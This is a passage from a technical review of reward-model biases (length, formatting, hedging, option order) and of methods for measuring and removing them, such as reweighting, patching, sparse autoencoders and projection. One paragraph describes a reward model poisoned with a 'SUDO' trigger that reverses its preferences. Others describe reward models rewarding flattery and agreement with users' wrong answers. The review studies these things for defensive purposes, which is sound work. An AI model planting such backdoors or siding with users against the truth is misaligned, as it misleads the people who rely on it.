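All these corrections start from someone's view of which features matter. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, instead start from a benchmark and work backwards to the training pairs. The benchmark, RM-Bench, has each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in Hard ones. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy comparisons and badly on Hard ones.

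The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a reward model, here Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset.
2. Sample 400 slightly altered copies of the network that still fit the training data well.
3. For every training pair, calculate how its loss varies across the copies together with the loss on Easy, Normal and Hard. If copies that do better on the pair also do better on Hard, extra weight on that pair should improve Hard.
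4. Work out the smallest change in weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and train a new model with those weights.

The quantity in the third step is the pair's susceptibility, −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss). If χ is the table of all susceptibilities, the weight of pair j is

ρ_j = 1 + α · (χ⁺ dμ)_j,

where dμ = (2, −1, −2) is the desired change in the three losses, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, and α sets the strength. Some weights come out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses. A finer version sets separate targets for five kinds of prompt, which makes fifteen targets. The figures below are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five training runs.

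| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the new model relies much less on style. Accuracy on the Normal comparisons fell slightly, so the model did not become a better judge of content. RM-Bench was both target and test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

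On prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The average weight of these pairs had fallen to 0.27, and for 27 per cent of them the weight was negative, so the new model had learned to prefer the refusal. When they reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard remained. Most of the drop therefore came from these pairs, which make up under 3 per cent of the data.

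The style bias itself has a more diffuse source, and the pairs in which the longer response won don't fully explain it. Those pairs tended to lose weight, but the correlation was only −0.23, and it almost vanished with fifteen targets. Reweighting by length alone did far worse. It overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more.

### What else retraining changes

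If two networks differ only in their training data, apart from chance variation between runs, a difference in their length bias comes from the data. But the networks may differ in every weight, so comparing them does not show which component carries the bias in either one.

Successful retraining also doesn't show that the bias could be removed from the original network. If the original model represents length and completeness with the same neurons, retraining may produce a new model that separates them, but ablating those neurons would still damage the original. This limitation matters to a developer who wants to repair an existing model, but not to one who only wants a better reward model.

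Retraining can also shift other preferences, as the overcorrection in Bharadwaj and colleagues' models showed. Zhang and colleagues tested FsfairX and NCSOFT's corrected version. The win rate for responses with bold text fell from 95.5 per cent with the original model to 77.5 per cent with the corrected one, but the win rate for responses with lists rose from 68.5 to 84 per cent.

### The base model's share

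Researchers can reverse the injection experiment by keeping the preference data fixed and changing the starting language model. This can show what a reward model keeps from the model it is built on.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preferences with the same settings. They then used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about communion, such as "love". The two base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

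Training on preference data reduced the difference but did not always remove it. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference shrank early and then stabilised about a third of the way through training. In runs on another dataset, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two families after that many.

Christian and colleagues measured these differences in values on one-word answers and did not test length or formatting. The evidence on surface features is weaker. In the first row of Zhang and colleagues' table, a reward model trained without any bold text still preferred the bold version 57.5 per cent of the time. They interpret this as a bias that survives filtering, and it could come from the base model, which uses a lot of bold text in its own answers. With 200 test pairs, though, 57.5 per cent is only just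 distinguishable from 50 per cent.

Reweighting the Skywork data with weights calculated on Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2B version of Gemma and 13.6 on the 27B version, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. The same change to the data had very different effects on different base models, although the learning rates also differed.

If part of a bias, such as a preference for bold text, comes from the base model, deleting the pairs that contain the feature is a poor remedy. The remaining pairs don't directly train the model to ignore bold text, so the original preference may persist. Adding pairs that differ only in bold text, labelled as ties, would train against it directly.

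## Does a neuron or direction that tracks a feature cause the bias?

Retraining can show that a bias came from the data. To find which part of a network carries it, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity without changing its weights. They usually start by recording that activity on many responses and searching for neurons or directions whose activity rises with response length. FsfairX has about 2.2 million neurons, so this kind of search will always find some that fit.

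A neuron whose activity rises with answer length may track word count, or it may respond to facts or paragraph breaks, which are more common in longer answers. Even a neuron that does track word count may not affect the reward model's score. Testing whether it does requires changing its activity and measuring the score again.

### Copying activity from one run into another

The standard way to test this is activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activity, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activity in that component. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks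 are.

For length bias, the two runs are B and B-long, the short answer about autumn leaves and its longer version. Write m(B) for the component's activity on B, and R(B-long, m(B)) for the reward of B-long when the component has that activity instead of its own. With G = R(B-long) − R(B),

necessity = [R(B-long) − R(B-long, m(B))] / G,

sufficiency = [R(B, m(B-long)) − R(B)] / G.

These are the shares of the length effect that the patch removes and produces, and they can be very different. Suppose length adds 1 point to the reward through two neurons, both off for B and on for B-long:

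| How the neurons act on the reward | Necessity of either neuron | Sufficiency of either neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds half a point | 50% | 50% |
| One is enough for the full point | 0% | 100% |
| The point requires both | 100% | 0% |

Testing only by removing activity from one neuron at a time will miss both neurons in the second row, and testing only by inserting activity will miss both in the third.

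Patching can also target a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1 along that direction, and a_A and a_B are the component's activity in the two runs, the patched activity is

a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B) v,

which replaces the part along v and leaves the rest of a_B as it was.

Length is awkward to patch because the two texts have different numbers of tokens, so most positions in one have no counterpart in the other. Fixing a neuron at its median value for both texts avoids this problem, but it tests only whether the neuron is necessary for the bias.

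A successful patch may not identify the source of an effect. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching results depend on the comparison text and the output measure, and that a component can matter without computing the property itself. The component may only pass on what an earlier layer produced.

### Fixing neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues used a three-step method that relies on medians to correct two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM, for five surface features at once. The features were length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt.

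1. Run 500 examples from RewardBench through the reward model and record every neuron's activity at the last token.
2. For each surface feature, rank the neurons by Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, and select the k highest and k lowest.
3. When scoring new responses, hold the selected neurons at their medians over the 500 examples.

If m(y) is the activity of the selected neurons on response y, and m* is the set of medians, the ordinary and corrected comparisons are

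total effect = r(y1, m(y1)) − r(y2, m(y2)),

controlled direct effect = r(y1, m*) − r(y2, m*).

A controlled direct effect is what remains of an effect when a mediator is held at a fixed value. The formula for it is equally valid for neurons picked at random. It gives a reward free of length bias only if the selected neurons carry the whole effect of length and nothing else of value. A correlation between the neurons and length doesn't establish either of these conditions.

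On the question about autumn leaves, FsfairX scored the answer with the invented hormone at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. With the neurons fixed, the scores were −3.1250 and −3.0625. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring the wrong answer fell from 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. This reversed the ranking, but the original gap was so small that almost any disturbance could have done the same.

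The benchmark results for FsfairX, in per cent, are more informative:

| Correction | Accuracy, preferred answer longer | Accuracy, preferred answer shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | Longer answer chosen when labelling data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14 | 77.93 | 88.43 | 49.82 | 63.19 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 82.39 | 59.55 | 41.11 |
| Regression calibration | 93.45 | 85.95 | 59.64 | 80.07 | 41.66 |
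| Neurons at medians | 95.25 | 78.02 | 88.95 | 49.04 | 63.35 |

The first two columns come from RewardBench. The figures in the second column are all consistent with a subset of 1,210 pairs, so the rise from 77.93 to 78.02 amounts to one pair. The length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character, got 87 more of these pairs right and 15 more of the others wrong. Regression calibration, which estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts that trend, gained 97 and lost 15, but it clearly overcorrected on RM-Bench. Shinoda and colleagues present such losses as a trade-off that their method avoids, but for FsfairX it does so by changing almost nothing.

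This result may mean that the 1,000 neurons selected for length track it without affecting the score, or that they affect the score but other neurons carry the same information. Either way, correlation was a poor guide to which neurons to fix. Shinoda and colleagues also found that most of the neurons that correlate best with the surface features are in early layers, and they conclude that the network mainly encodes bias there. But their finding shows only where one can read the features, which may not be where they affect the reward.

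The method had a larger effect on GRM. GRM chose the longer answer 51.71 per cent of the time, down from 54.85, and its accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 45.68 to 47.59 per cent. But the method fixed 21,500 of GRM's neurons, or 1.7 per cent, compared with 1,900 in FsfairX. Fixing that many neurons of any kind might weaken a preference for long answers.

A control could settle this by fixing equally many randomly chosen neurons in the same layers at their own medians, and repeating this with many random sets. Shinoda and colleagues chose the number of neurons for each surface feature by trying 100 combinations on their validation examples, so the random sets should get the same tuning. If the random sets also lowered the share of longer answers by 3 points, choosing neurons by their correlation with length would have contributed nothing. The paper reports no such control. It also doesn't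 measure the effect of length on counterfactual pairs before and after the intervention, which would show whether the neurons represent length itself or something that accompanies it.

### Better policies, for unclear reasons

Shinoda and colleagues also trained policies. For each of 60,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst of five answers. The researchers then trained a language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the policy's answers against its own.

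| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled: uncorrected | Length-controlled: medians | Length-controlled: length penalty | Raw: uncorrected | Raw: medians | Raw: length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 37.53 | 41.89 | 44.49 | 47.47 | 50.13 | 40.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 37.78 | 39.49 | 44.03 | 49.74 | 51.19 | 46.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 58.77 | 59.19 | 61.52 | 57.24 | 56.62 | 50.04 |
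| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 55.32 | 57.76 | 60.96 | 58.56 | 60.52 | 54.56 |

Fixing the neurons raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases and the raw win rate in three. With Llama, GRM's corrected labels did slightly better than labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, which gave win rates of 40.63 and 49.61 per cent. The length penalty did better on the length-controlled win rate and worse on the raw one. Scores on MT-Bench, a second test judged by a language model, changed by at most 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

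A reduction in length bias can't explain all of these gains. FsfairX chose longer answers as often after the correction as before, yet both policies trained on its labels improved. The Llama policy trained on GRM's labels gained the most, and its answers became slightly longer.

Some of the gains may be noise. On 805 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. Shinoda and colleagues also retrained Llama with FsfairX's labels while leaving out one group of neurons at a time. Leaving out the 1,000 length neurons lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points, and so did leaving out the 100 neurons for exclamation marks. Those 100 neurons may be unusually important, or differences of this size may arise by chance.

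### Contribution to the reward is not effect on the reward

An alternative to looking for neurons that track length is to find the components that contribute most to the reward. A component's attribution is its exact share of the reward. In Nadaf's library, computing attributions for a pair of answers takes about 10 seconds, while patching every component takes about half an hour, so attribution would save time if it predicted the results of patching.

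Nadaf compared the two measures for 64 components, the attention and feed-forward parts of 32 layers, in a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and in ArmoRM. The patching copied each component's activity from the worse answer into the run on the better one. The rank correlation between the measures, which would be 1 if they ranked the components identically, averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Each average covers only three pairs of answers, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety.

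On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the feed-forward part of the last layer had the largest attribution, 5.60 points, but patching the late feed-forward parts had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, but that can't be right for the last layer, because no later layer exists to compensate. If this component's contribution had differed by 5.60 points between the two answers, swapping it would have changed the reward by roughly that much. The component more likely contributes a similar amount to both answers, in which case its large contribution to one score explains little about why one answer beats the other.

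The largest patching effect, 30.31 points, came from the feed-forward part of the first layer. The rewards for the two answers in a helpfulness pair differ by only 6.4 points on average, so a patch that only made the better answer look like the worse one should change the reward by about that much. An effect several times larger suggests that the patch put the network into a state that neither answer produces, which makes the result weak evidence that the first layer judges helpfulness.

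Measures that take less compute than patching do better in some other settings. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched attention heads in language models to study sycophancy and lying. The effect of patching a head correlated at 0.41 to 0.61 with the difference in the head's activity between conditions, so this difference is a useful first filter but can't replace patching.

Nadaf also came closer to testing sufficiency by adding directions for six concepts to the network's activity and measuring the reward. In Skywork, adding the direction for agreement raised the reward by 1.002 points per unit, in a nearly perfect straight line. The slopes for all six concepts are between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w. One would expect this from adding a vector close to the reward head, where the arithmetic guarantees a straight line, so the slopes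 provide little evidence beyond the cosines.

They also don't show how the reward model treats the concepts in text. Directions for confidence and hedging both raised the reward, though the concepts are near opposites. When Nadaf compared pairs of texts instead, Skywork scored the more confident and more sycophantic versions lower. Nadaf used only two pairs for each concept, but the conflict is a reason to test a direction with the amount of activity that real texts produce rather than an arbitrary amount.

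### How ablations mislead

Redundancy is still a problem wherever later layers exist. A network may hold several copies of the same information, and later components may compensate for an ablated one. Makelov and colleagues credit McGrath and colleagues (2023) with showing that language models contain backup components that are normally inactive and become active when a researcher ablates an earlier one. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. Ablating suspected copies together is a better test, and so is holding later components at their usual values during the ablation.

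Patching a direction can also produce an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit tracks the input but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first two units. Patching along v from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden activity from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 + 1 = 3. The patch appears to succeed completely, although the third unit never changed. It worked by using variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the second, which is normally zero.

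They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In the sentences they used, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. They searched a feed-forward layer for a direction that would flip the model's information about which name came first. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer did not reduce it. When they dropped the part of the direction that can't reach the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, kept nearly all of its effect in this test.

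*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this diagnosis. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are arbitrary in the three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. In a real network, though, such a rotation would have to mix different components. Whether or not the diagnosis is right, a direction needs further tests if patching it has a large effect but patching the whole component has none.

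Holding a neuron's activation constant can create a bias that the reward model didn't have. Suppose one neuron adds a point for length and another subtracts a point, so that length has no effect on the reward. Holding the second neuron constant would create a length bias of one point.

An intervention may also push activity outside its normal range. Suppose two neurons have activity (0, 10) on half of all responses and (10, 0) on the other half. Each neuron's median is 5, but the network has never processed (5, 5), and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to either neuron's usual role. Setting thousands of neurons to their separate medians carries this risk. Nadaf's library includes a check, based on *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), that measures how far the patched activity lies from normal activity, allowing for how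 its entries usually vary together. The check treats a distant patch as harmless if it has little effect, but a large effect may come from an unrelated part of the network.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several things, so some researchers intervene on the output of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that approximates an activity vector h as

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ,

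where the dᵢ are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the amounts fᵢ are zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. The hope is that one latent will track bold text and little else, so that setting its fᵢ to zero removes bold text and leaves the rest.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this on six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and a second version of each with the same words and no markup. They found the latents that were reliably more active on the Markdown versions, selected the top ten from the first ten layers, and set those to zero. Because the pairs differ only in markup, this method is much less open to confounding than selecting latents by their correlation with Markdown across natural answers.

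On RM-Bench, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard comparisons but fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to about 30. Some of the gap should remain, since RM-Bench's styles differ in detail as well as markup.

The study doesn't test the effect of removing random latents. It also doesn't report accuracy when the autoencoder rebuilds the activity with no latent removed, although rebuilding a single layer this way shifts rewards by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Still, general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the main result. Damage would pull all accuracies towards 50 per cent, but the Skywork model's accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 47.3 to 56.5 per cent, while its accuracy on Normal ones fell by less than a point. This is good evidence that these latents carry part of the effect of formatting.

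The same latents can have different effects in different reward models. Sun and colleagues selected latents on Skywork and then removed them from the Tulu 3 reward model. Hard accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent and Normal accuracy from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent. Removing the latents reversed the bias and made the model worse at judging content.

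*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a reward model whose bias has a known cause. Other researchers had poisoned its training data so that the word "SUDO" at the end of a prompt reverses its preferences. Suppressing the latents that the trigger activates restored the right preference in 95.1 per cent of affected pairs from a harmlessness dataset, and 95.6 per cent of the preferences without the trigger stayed correct. This is strong evidence that those latents are necessary for the reversal, an effect that starts from one token.

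Effects spread over many words were harder to remove. In the same study, GPT-4o paraphrased pairs of answers until the reward model's preference flipped. Suppressing latents restored the original preference in 26 to 44 per cent of these pairs across four reward models. It also lowered the RewardBench 2 score of one of these models, built on Qwen3 4B, from 83.0 to 59.6 per cent.

Latents can be redundant too. Riggs and Brinkmann, in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), studied an older reward model that gave higher rewards to answers containing "You're right. I'm wrong." Removing three latents that respond to such phrases lowered the reward, but not to the level of the answer without the phrase. The model also penalised repeated text, and for this they found a second latent that responds to punctuation after a repetition. Removing both latents closed more of the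 gap than removing one, but some of the penalty remained across 20 combinations of prompts and paraphrases.

Riggs and Brinkmann selected latents by their effect on the reward. They used gradients to estimate the effect of each of the 32,000 latents in a layer, then ablated the top 300 one at a time to check the estimates. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) provides some support for selecting by effect. It found that in Gemma 2 language models, the latents whose activity best matched a concept in the input were relatively ineffective at changing what the model wrote. Latents whose effect on the output matched the concept worked much better.

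But selecting latents by estimated effect isn't always better than selecting them by correlation. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared the two methods on a language model's stereotypes about professions. Removing latents selected by effect reduced racial stereotyping by 34.2 per cent and lowered accuracy at recognising which group a name belongs to by 2.1 per cent. For stereotypes about education, removing latents selected by effect increased bias by 75.5 per cent, because the model began to assign a bachelor's degree to nearly everyone. Removing latents selected by correlation reduced that bias by 30.7 per cent. Researchers therefore still need to test what an ablation does, whichever method they use to select the latents.

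Sun and colleagues also tried a version without the autoencoder. They took the average difference in activity between Markdown and plain answers and subtracted it from every answer, layer by layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent, which they attribute to content signals mixed into the difference. However, this edit subtracts the same vector from both answers in a pair, so in a purely linear network it would change both rewards equally without changing their ranking. The drop must therefore involve the network's nonlinear parts. A likely cause is that the edit pushed plain answers, which had no markup to remove, outside the normal range of activity. A fairer test would remove from each answer only its own activity along the direction.

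## Which biases can be projected out of a reward model, and at what cost?

Null-space projection removes only the part of each answer's activations that lies along a given direction. Fein and colleagues tested it on five reward models and several biases, and their results are the best evidence so far on which biases it can remove.

The method first needs a direction. One collects responses with the feature and responses without it, records the last hidden state h for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

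p = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

The result is a difference-of-means probe, scaled to length 1. The projection then replaces each hidden state by

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Here p·h measures how far the response lies along the probe. The projection removes all of that component when α = 1 and half of it when α = 0.5. Fein and colleagues fitted most of their probes on about 500 examples per dataset. The network doesn't need retraining.

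If the reward head is linear, changing h in this way has the same effect as changing the head. Putting h′ into r = w·h + b gives

r′ = r − α(w·p)(p·h), which is the reward with new weights w′ = w − α(w·p)p.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, point out the same equivalence for text classifiers. The projection is equivalent to subtracting the probe's reading from the reward, scaled by w·p, which measures how strongly the head already uses that direction. This removes the feature's bonus when w·p is positive and its penalty when w·p is negative, so a developer doesn't have to know beforehand which way the bias runs.

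### A clean probe and a mixed one

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, length and quality, and the reward weights are w = (1, 2). A probe that picks up only length is p = (1, 0). Projecting it out with α = 1 gives the weights (0, 2), so length no longer affects the reward and the weight on quality is unchanged.

Now suppose that the long answers used to build the probe were also better: on average 4 units longer and 3 units higher in quality. The difference of means is (4, 3), and scaling it to length 1 gives p = (0.8, 0.6). Then w·p = 2, and the new weights are

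(1, 2) − 2 · (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8).

The corrected reward penalises length and has lost 60 per cent of its weight on quality.

| Change to an answer | Original reward | After the clean probe | After the mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units longer, same quality | +4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 3 units better, same length | +6 | +6 | +2.4 |
| Both | +10 | +6 | 0 |

The last row contains a zero because setting α = 1 always puts the new weights at right angles to the probe, which gives the two groups that defined the probe exactly the same average reward. A developer who checks the correction on those examples will find that the long answers have lost their advantage, even if they deserved part of it.

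A mixed probe can also damage a reward model that had no length bias. If the original weights are (0, 2), the same projection gives (−0.96, 1.28). Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced this failure in a text classifier trained to detect number words. They arranged the data so that sentences with number words tended to be longer, then took a classifier that ignored length and repeatedly projected out directions that predicted length. In the version where length and label agreed 80 per cent of the time, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points. After enough rounds, accuracy dropped to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

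They used trained classifiers as probes, but the difficulty is more general. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if an attribute and a task label are correlated, no representation can keep a linear signal for the task while giving the attribute's two groups equal averages both overall and within each task class. Their remedy, tested on face photographs and chest X-rays, is to remove the differences between the groups within each class and keep the overall difference. For a reward model, that would mean building the length probe from long and short answers of equal quality.

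A weaker projection can partly make up for a mixed probe. In the example, α = 0.625 gives the weights (0, 1.25), which rank answers by quality alone. But finding that value requires test pairs that differ in length but not in quality, and anyone with such pairs could build a clean probe from them instead.

### Verbose answers to maths problems

Fein and colleagues' length probe comes close to the clean case because both groups of answers are correct. A language model expanded concise, correct solutions to school mathematics problems into verbose ones, and the probe is the average difference between the verbose and concise solutions. Each problem also had an incorrect solution about as long as the concise one (184 and 171 words on average, respectively).

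Fein and colleagues tested the probe on three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa. The table shows the percentage of the time each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct: before | Concise correct: after | Verbose correct: before | Verbose correct: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
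| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the correct and incorrect solutions had similar lengths, but it picked the correct one 84 per cent of the time when that solution was padded. After the projection, it was at chance in both cases. The four newer models have the opposite bias, against verbose solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B was 25 points less accurate on verbose solutions, and the projection reduced this gap to about 6 points. The projection had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B. The gap narrowed from 7.5 points to 5.5, and the gain on verbose solutions was not statistically significant.

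All four newer models nevertheless give higher rewards to longer answers when the answers to all RewardBench 2 prompts are pooled. The correlation between length and reward is 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B and as high as 0.465 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. An auditor who relied on pooled correlations would recommend a length penalty for models that already penalise verbosity in matched pairs.

RewardBench 2 can also be used to test whether a direction found in mathematics solutions tracks length elsewhere. It does for DeBERTa, where removing the direction lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. For AllenAI-Llama-8B the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, as one would expect from removing a penalty on verbosity, and for the Skywork models it barely changed. The same correction can therefore seem to work in matched pairs but fail in the pooled correlation. The matched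 pairs are the better guide because the long and short answers on RewardBench 2 also differ in content.

### Hedging and the order of options

The hedging probe compares the same answer after two different openings, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and "The answer is". Fein and colleagues wanted a reward model to rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

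The original models mostly failed at the bottom of this order. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong answer 2.4 per cent of the time before the projection and 47.1 per cent after it. Hedging the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average before the projection. Afterwards the drop was between −3.6 and +1.8 points.

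Rates near 50 per cent are expected, because the projection equalises the average rewards of hedged and direct answers. Fein and colleagues' breakdown of the remaining preferences is more informative. They split the questions by whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly without any hedging. Where it had, every model on every dataset still preferred the direct form of the correct answer, 56 to 77 per cent of the time. Where it hadn't, the hedged form was preferred in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. So after the projection, the preferences depended partly on whether the model could answer the question, which the general bias against hedging had hidden.

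It also had a drawback by the study's own standard. On MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer correctly, its rate of preferring the direct correct answer fell from 99.7 per cent to 65.4 per cent.

Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. To remove the bias, they used one probe per position, made the probes perpendicular to each other, and projected them all out. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The effect on the other models was modest. The standard deviation fell significantly on three of four datasets for AllenAI-Llama-8B, on two for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and on none for the remaining two models.

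### How strong should the projection be?

Fein and colleagues set α to 1 in all but one experiment. In that experiment, they appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should give its highest score to the high-confidence version on questions it can answer itself. They measured calibration with a rank correlation between the confidence level of the top-scoring version and whether the model had picked the right answer.

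| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for both Qwen-based models and cut it by more than half for both Llama-based ones. The best setting for Skywork-Llama-8B was no better than the unmodified model, given the margin of error. The Llama-based models started out better calibrated, so their preference for stated confidence probably contained more real information, which projection removed along with the bias. The right α differs between models, and a developer can find it only with a set of questions whose answers are known.

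### Effects on accuracy and on selection

Projecting out one bias could make the reward model less accurate elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, the five models averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy before any projection and at worst 69.3 per cent after one, even with several sets of probes removed together. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss stayed within 5 points, roughly the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. That margin is generous, since a model could drop several places and still pass, but the measured losses were far smaller. The largest among the newer models was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

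Removing these directions changed the gaps between scores much more than it changed accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher. In one of the Skywork models, the average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 was 20.2 points. Removing the hedging direction cut it to 5.2, and removing the position directions cut it to 11.9. Fein and colleagues interpret the narrower gaps as the removal of spurious correlations. Whatever the cause, a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the old β would move much less from the reference policy, so β needs to be retuned.

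Best-of-N selection is not affected by that, and Fein and colleagues tried it with N = 64. On school mathematics, with new probes fitted to the generated solutions, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. Their correlations were at most 0.03 before the projection, so it had little to improve.

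For the test on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new probe instead of reusing the one from mathematics, because the data used to build a probe matter. This suggests that a reward model's length direction depends on the kind of answer. They sampled 64 answers to each of 293 prompts and contrasted the two longest with the two shortest, without controlling for quality. On 512 other prompts, this probe reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to about 0.04. With four of the five reward models, the length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected model's choices was between 51.5 and 54.4 per cent. With AllenAI-Llama-8B it was 46.2 per cent, significantly worse than no correction. One possible reason is that the longest answers also differed from the shortest in completeness or coherence, so the probe captured more than length.

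Regression calibration, the method that overcorrected in Shinoda and colleagues' tests, cut the average pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average within-prompt correlation, the one that matters for selection, rose slightly, to 0.116.

### Agreement with the user

The projection failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question, and first looked only at questions that the reward model could answer without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still agreed with it from 24 per cent of the time (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63 per cent (DeBERTa).

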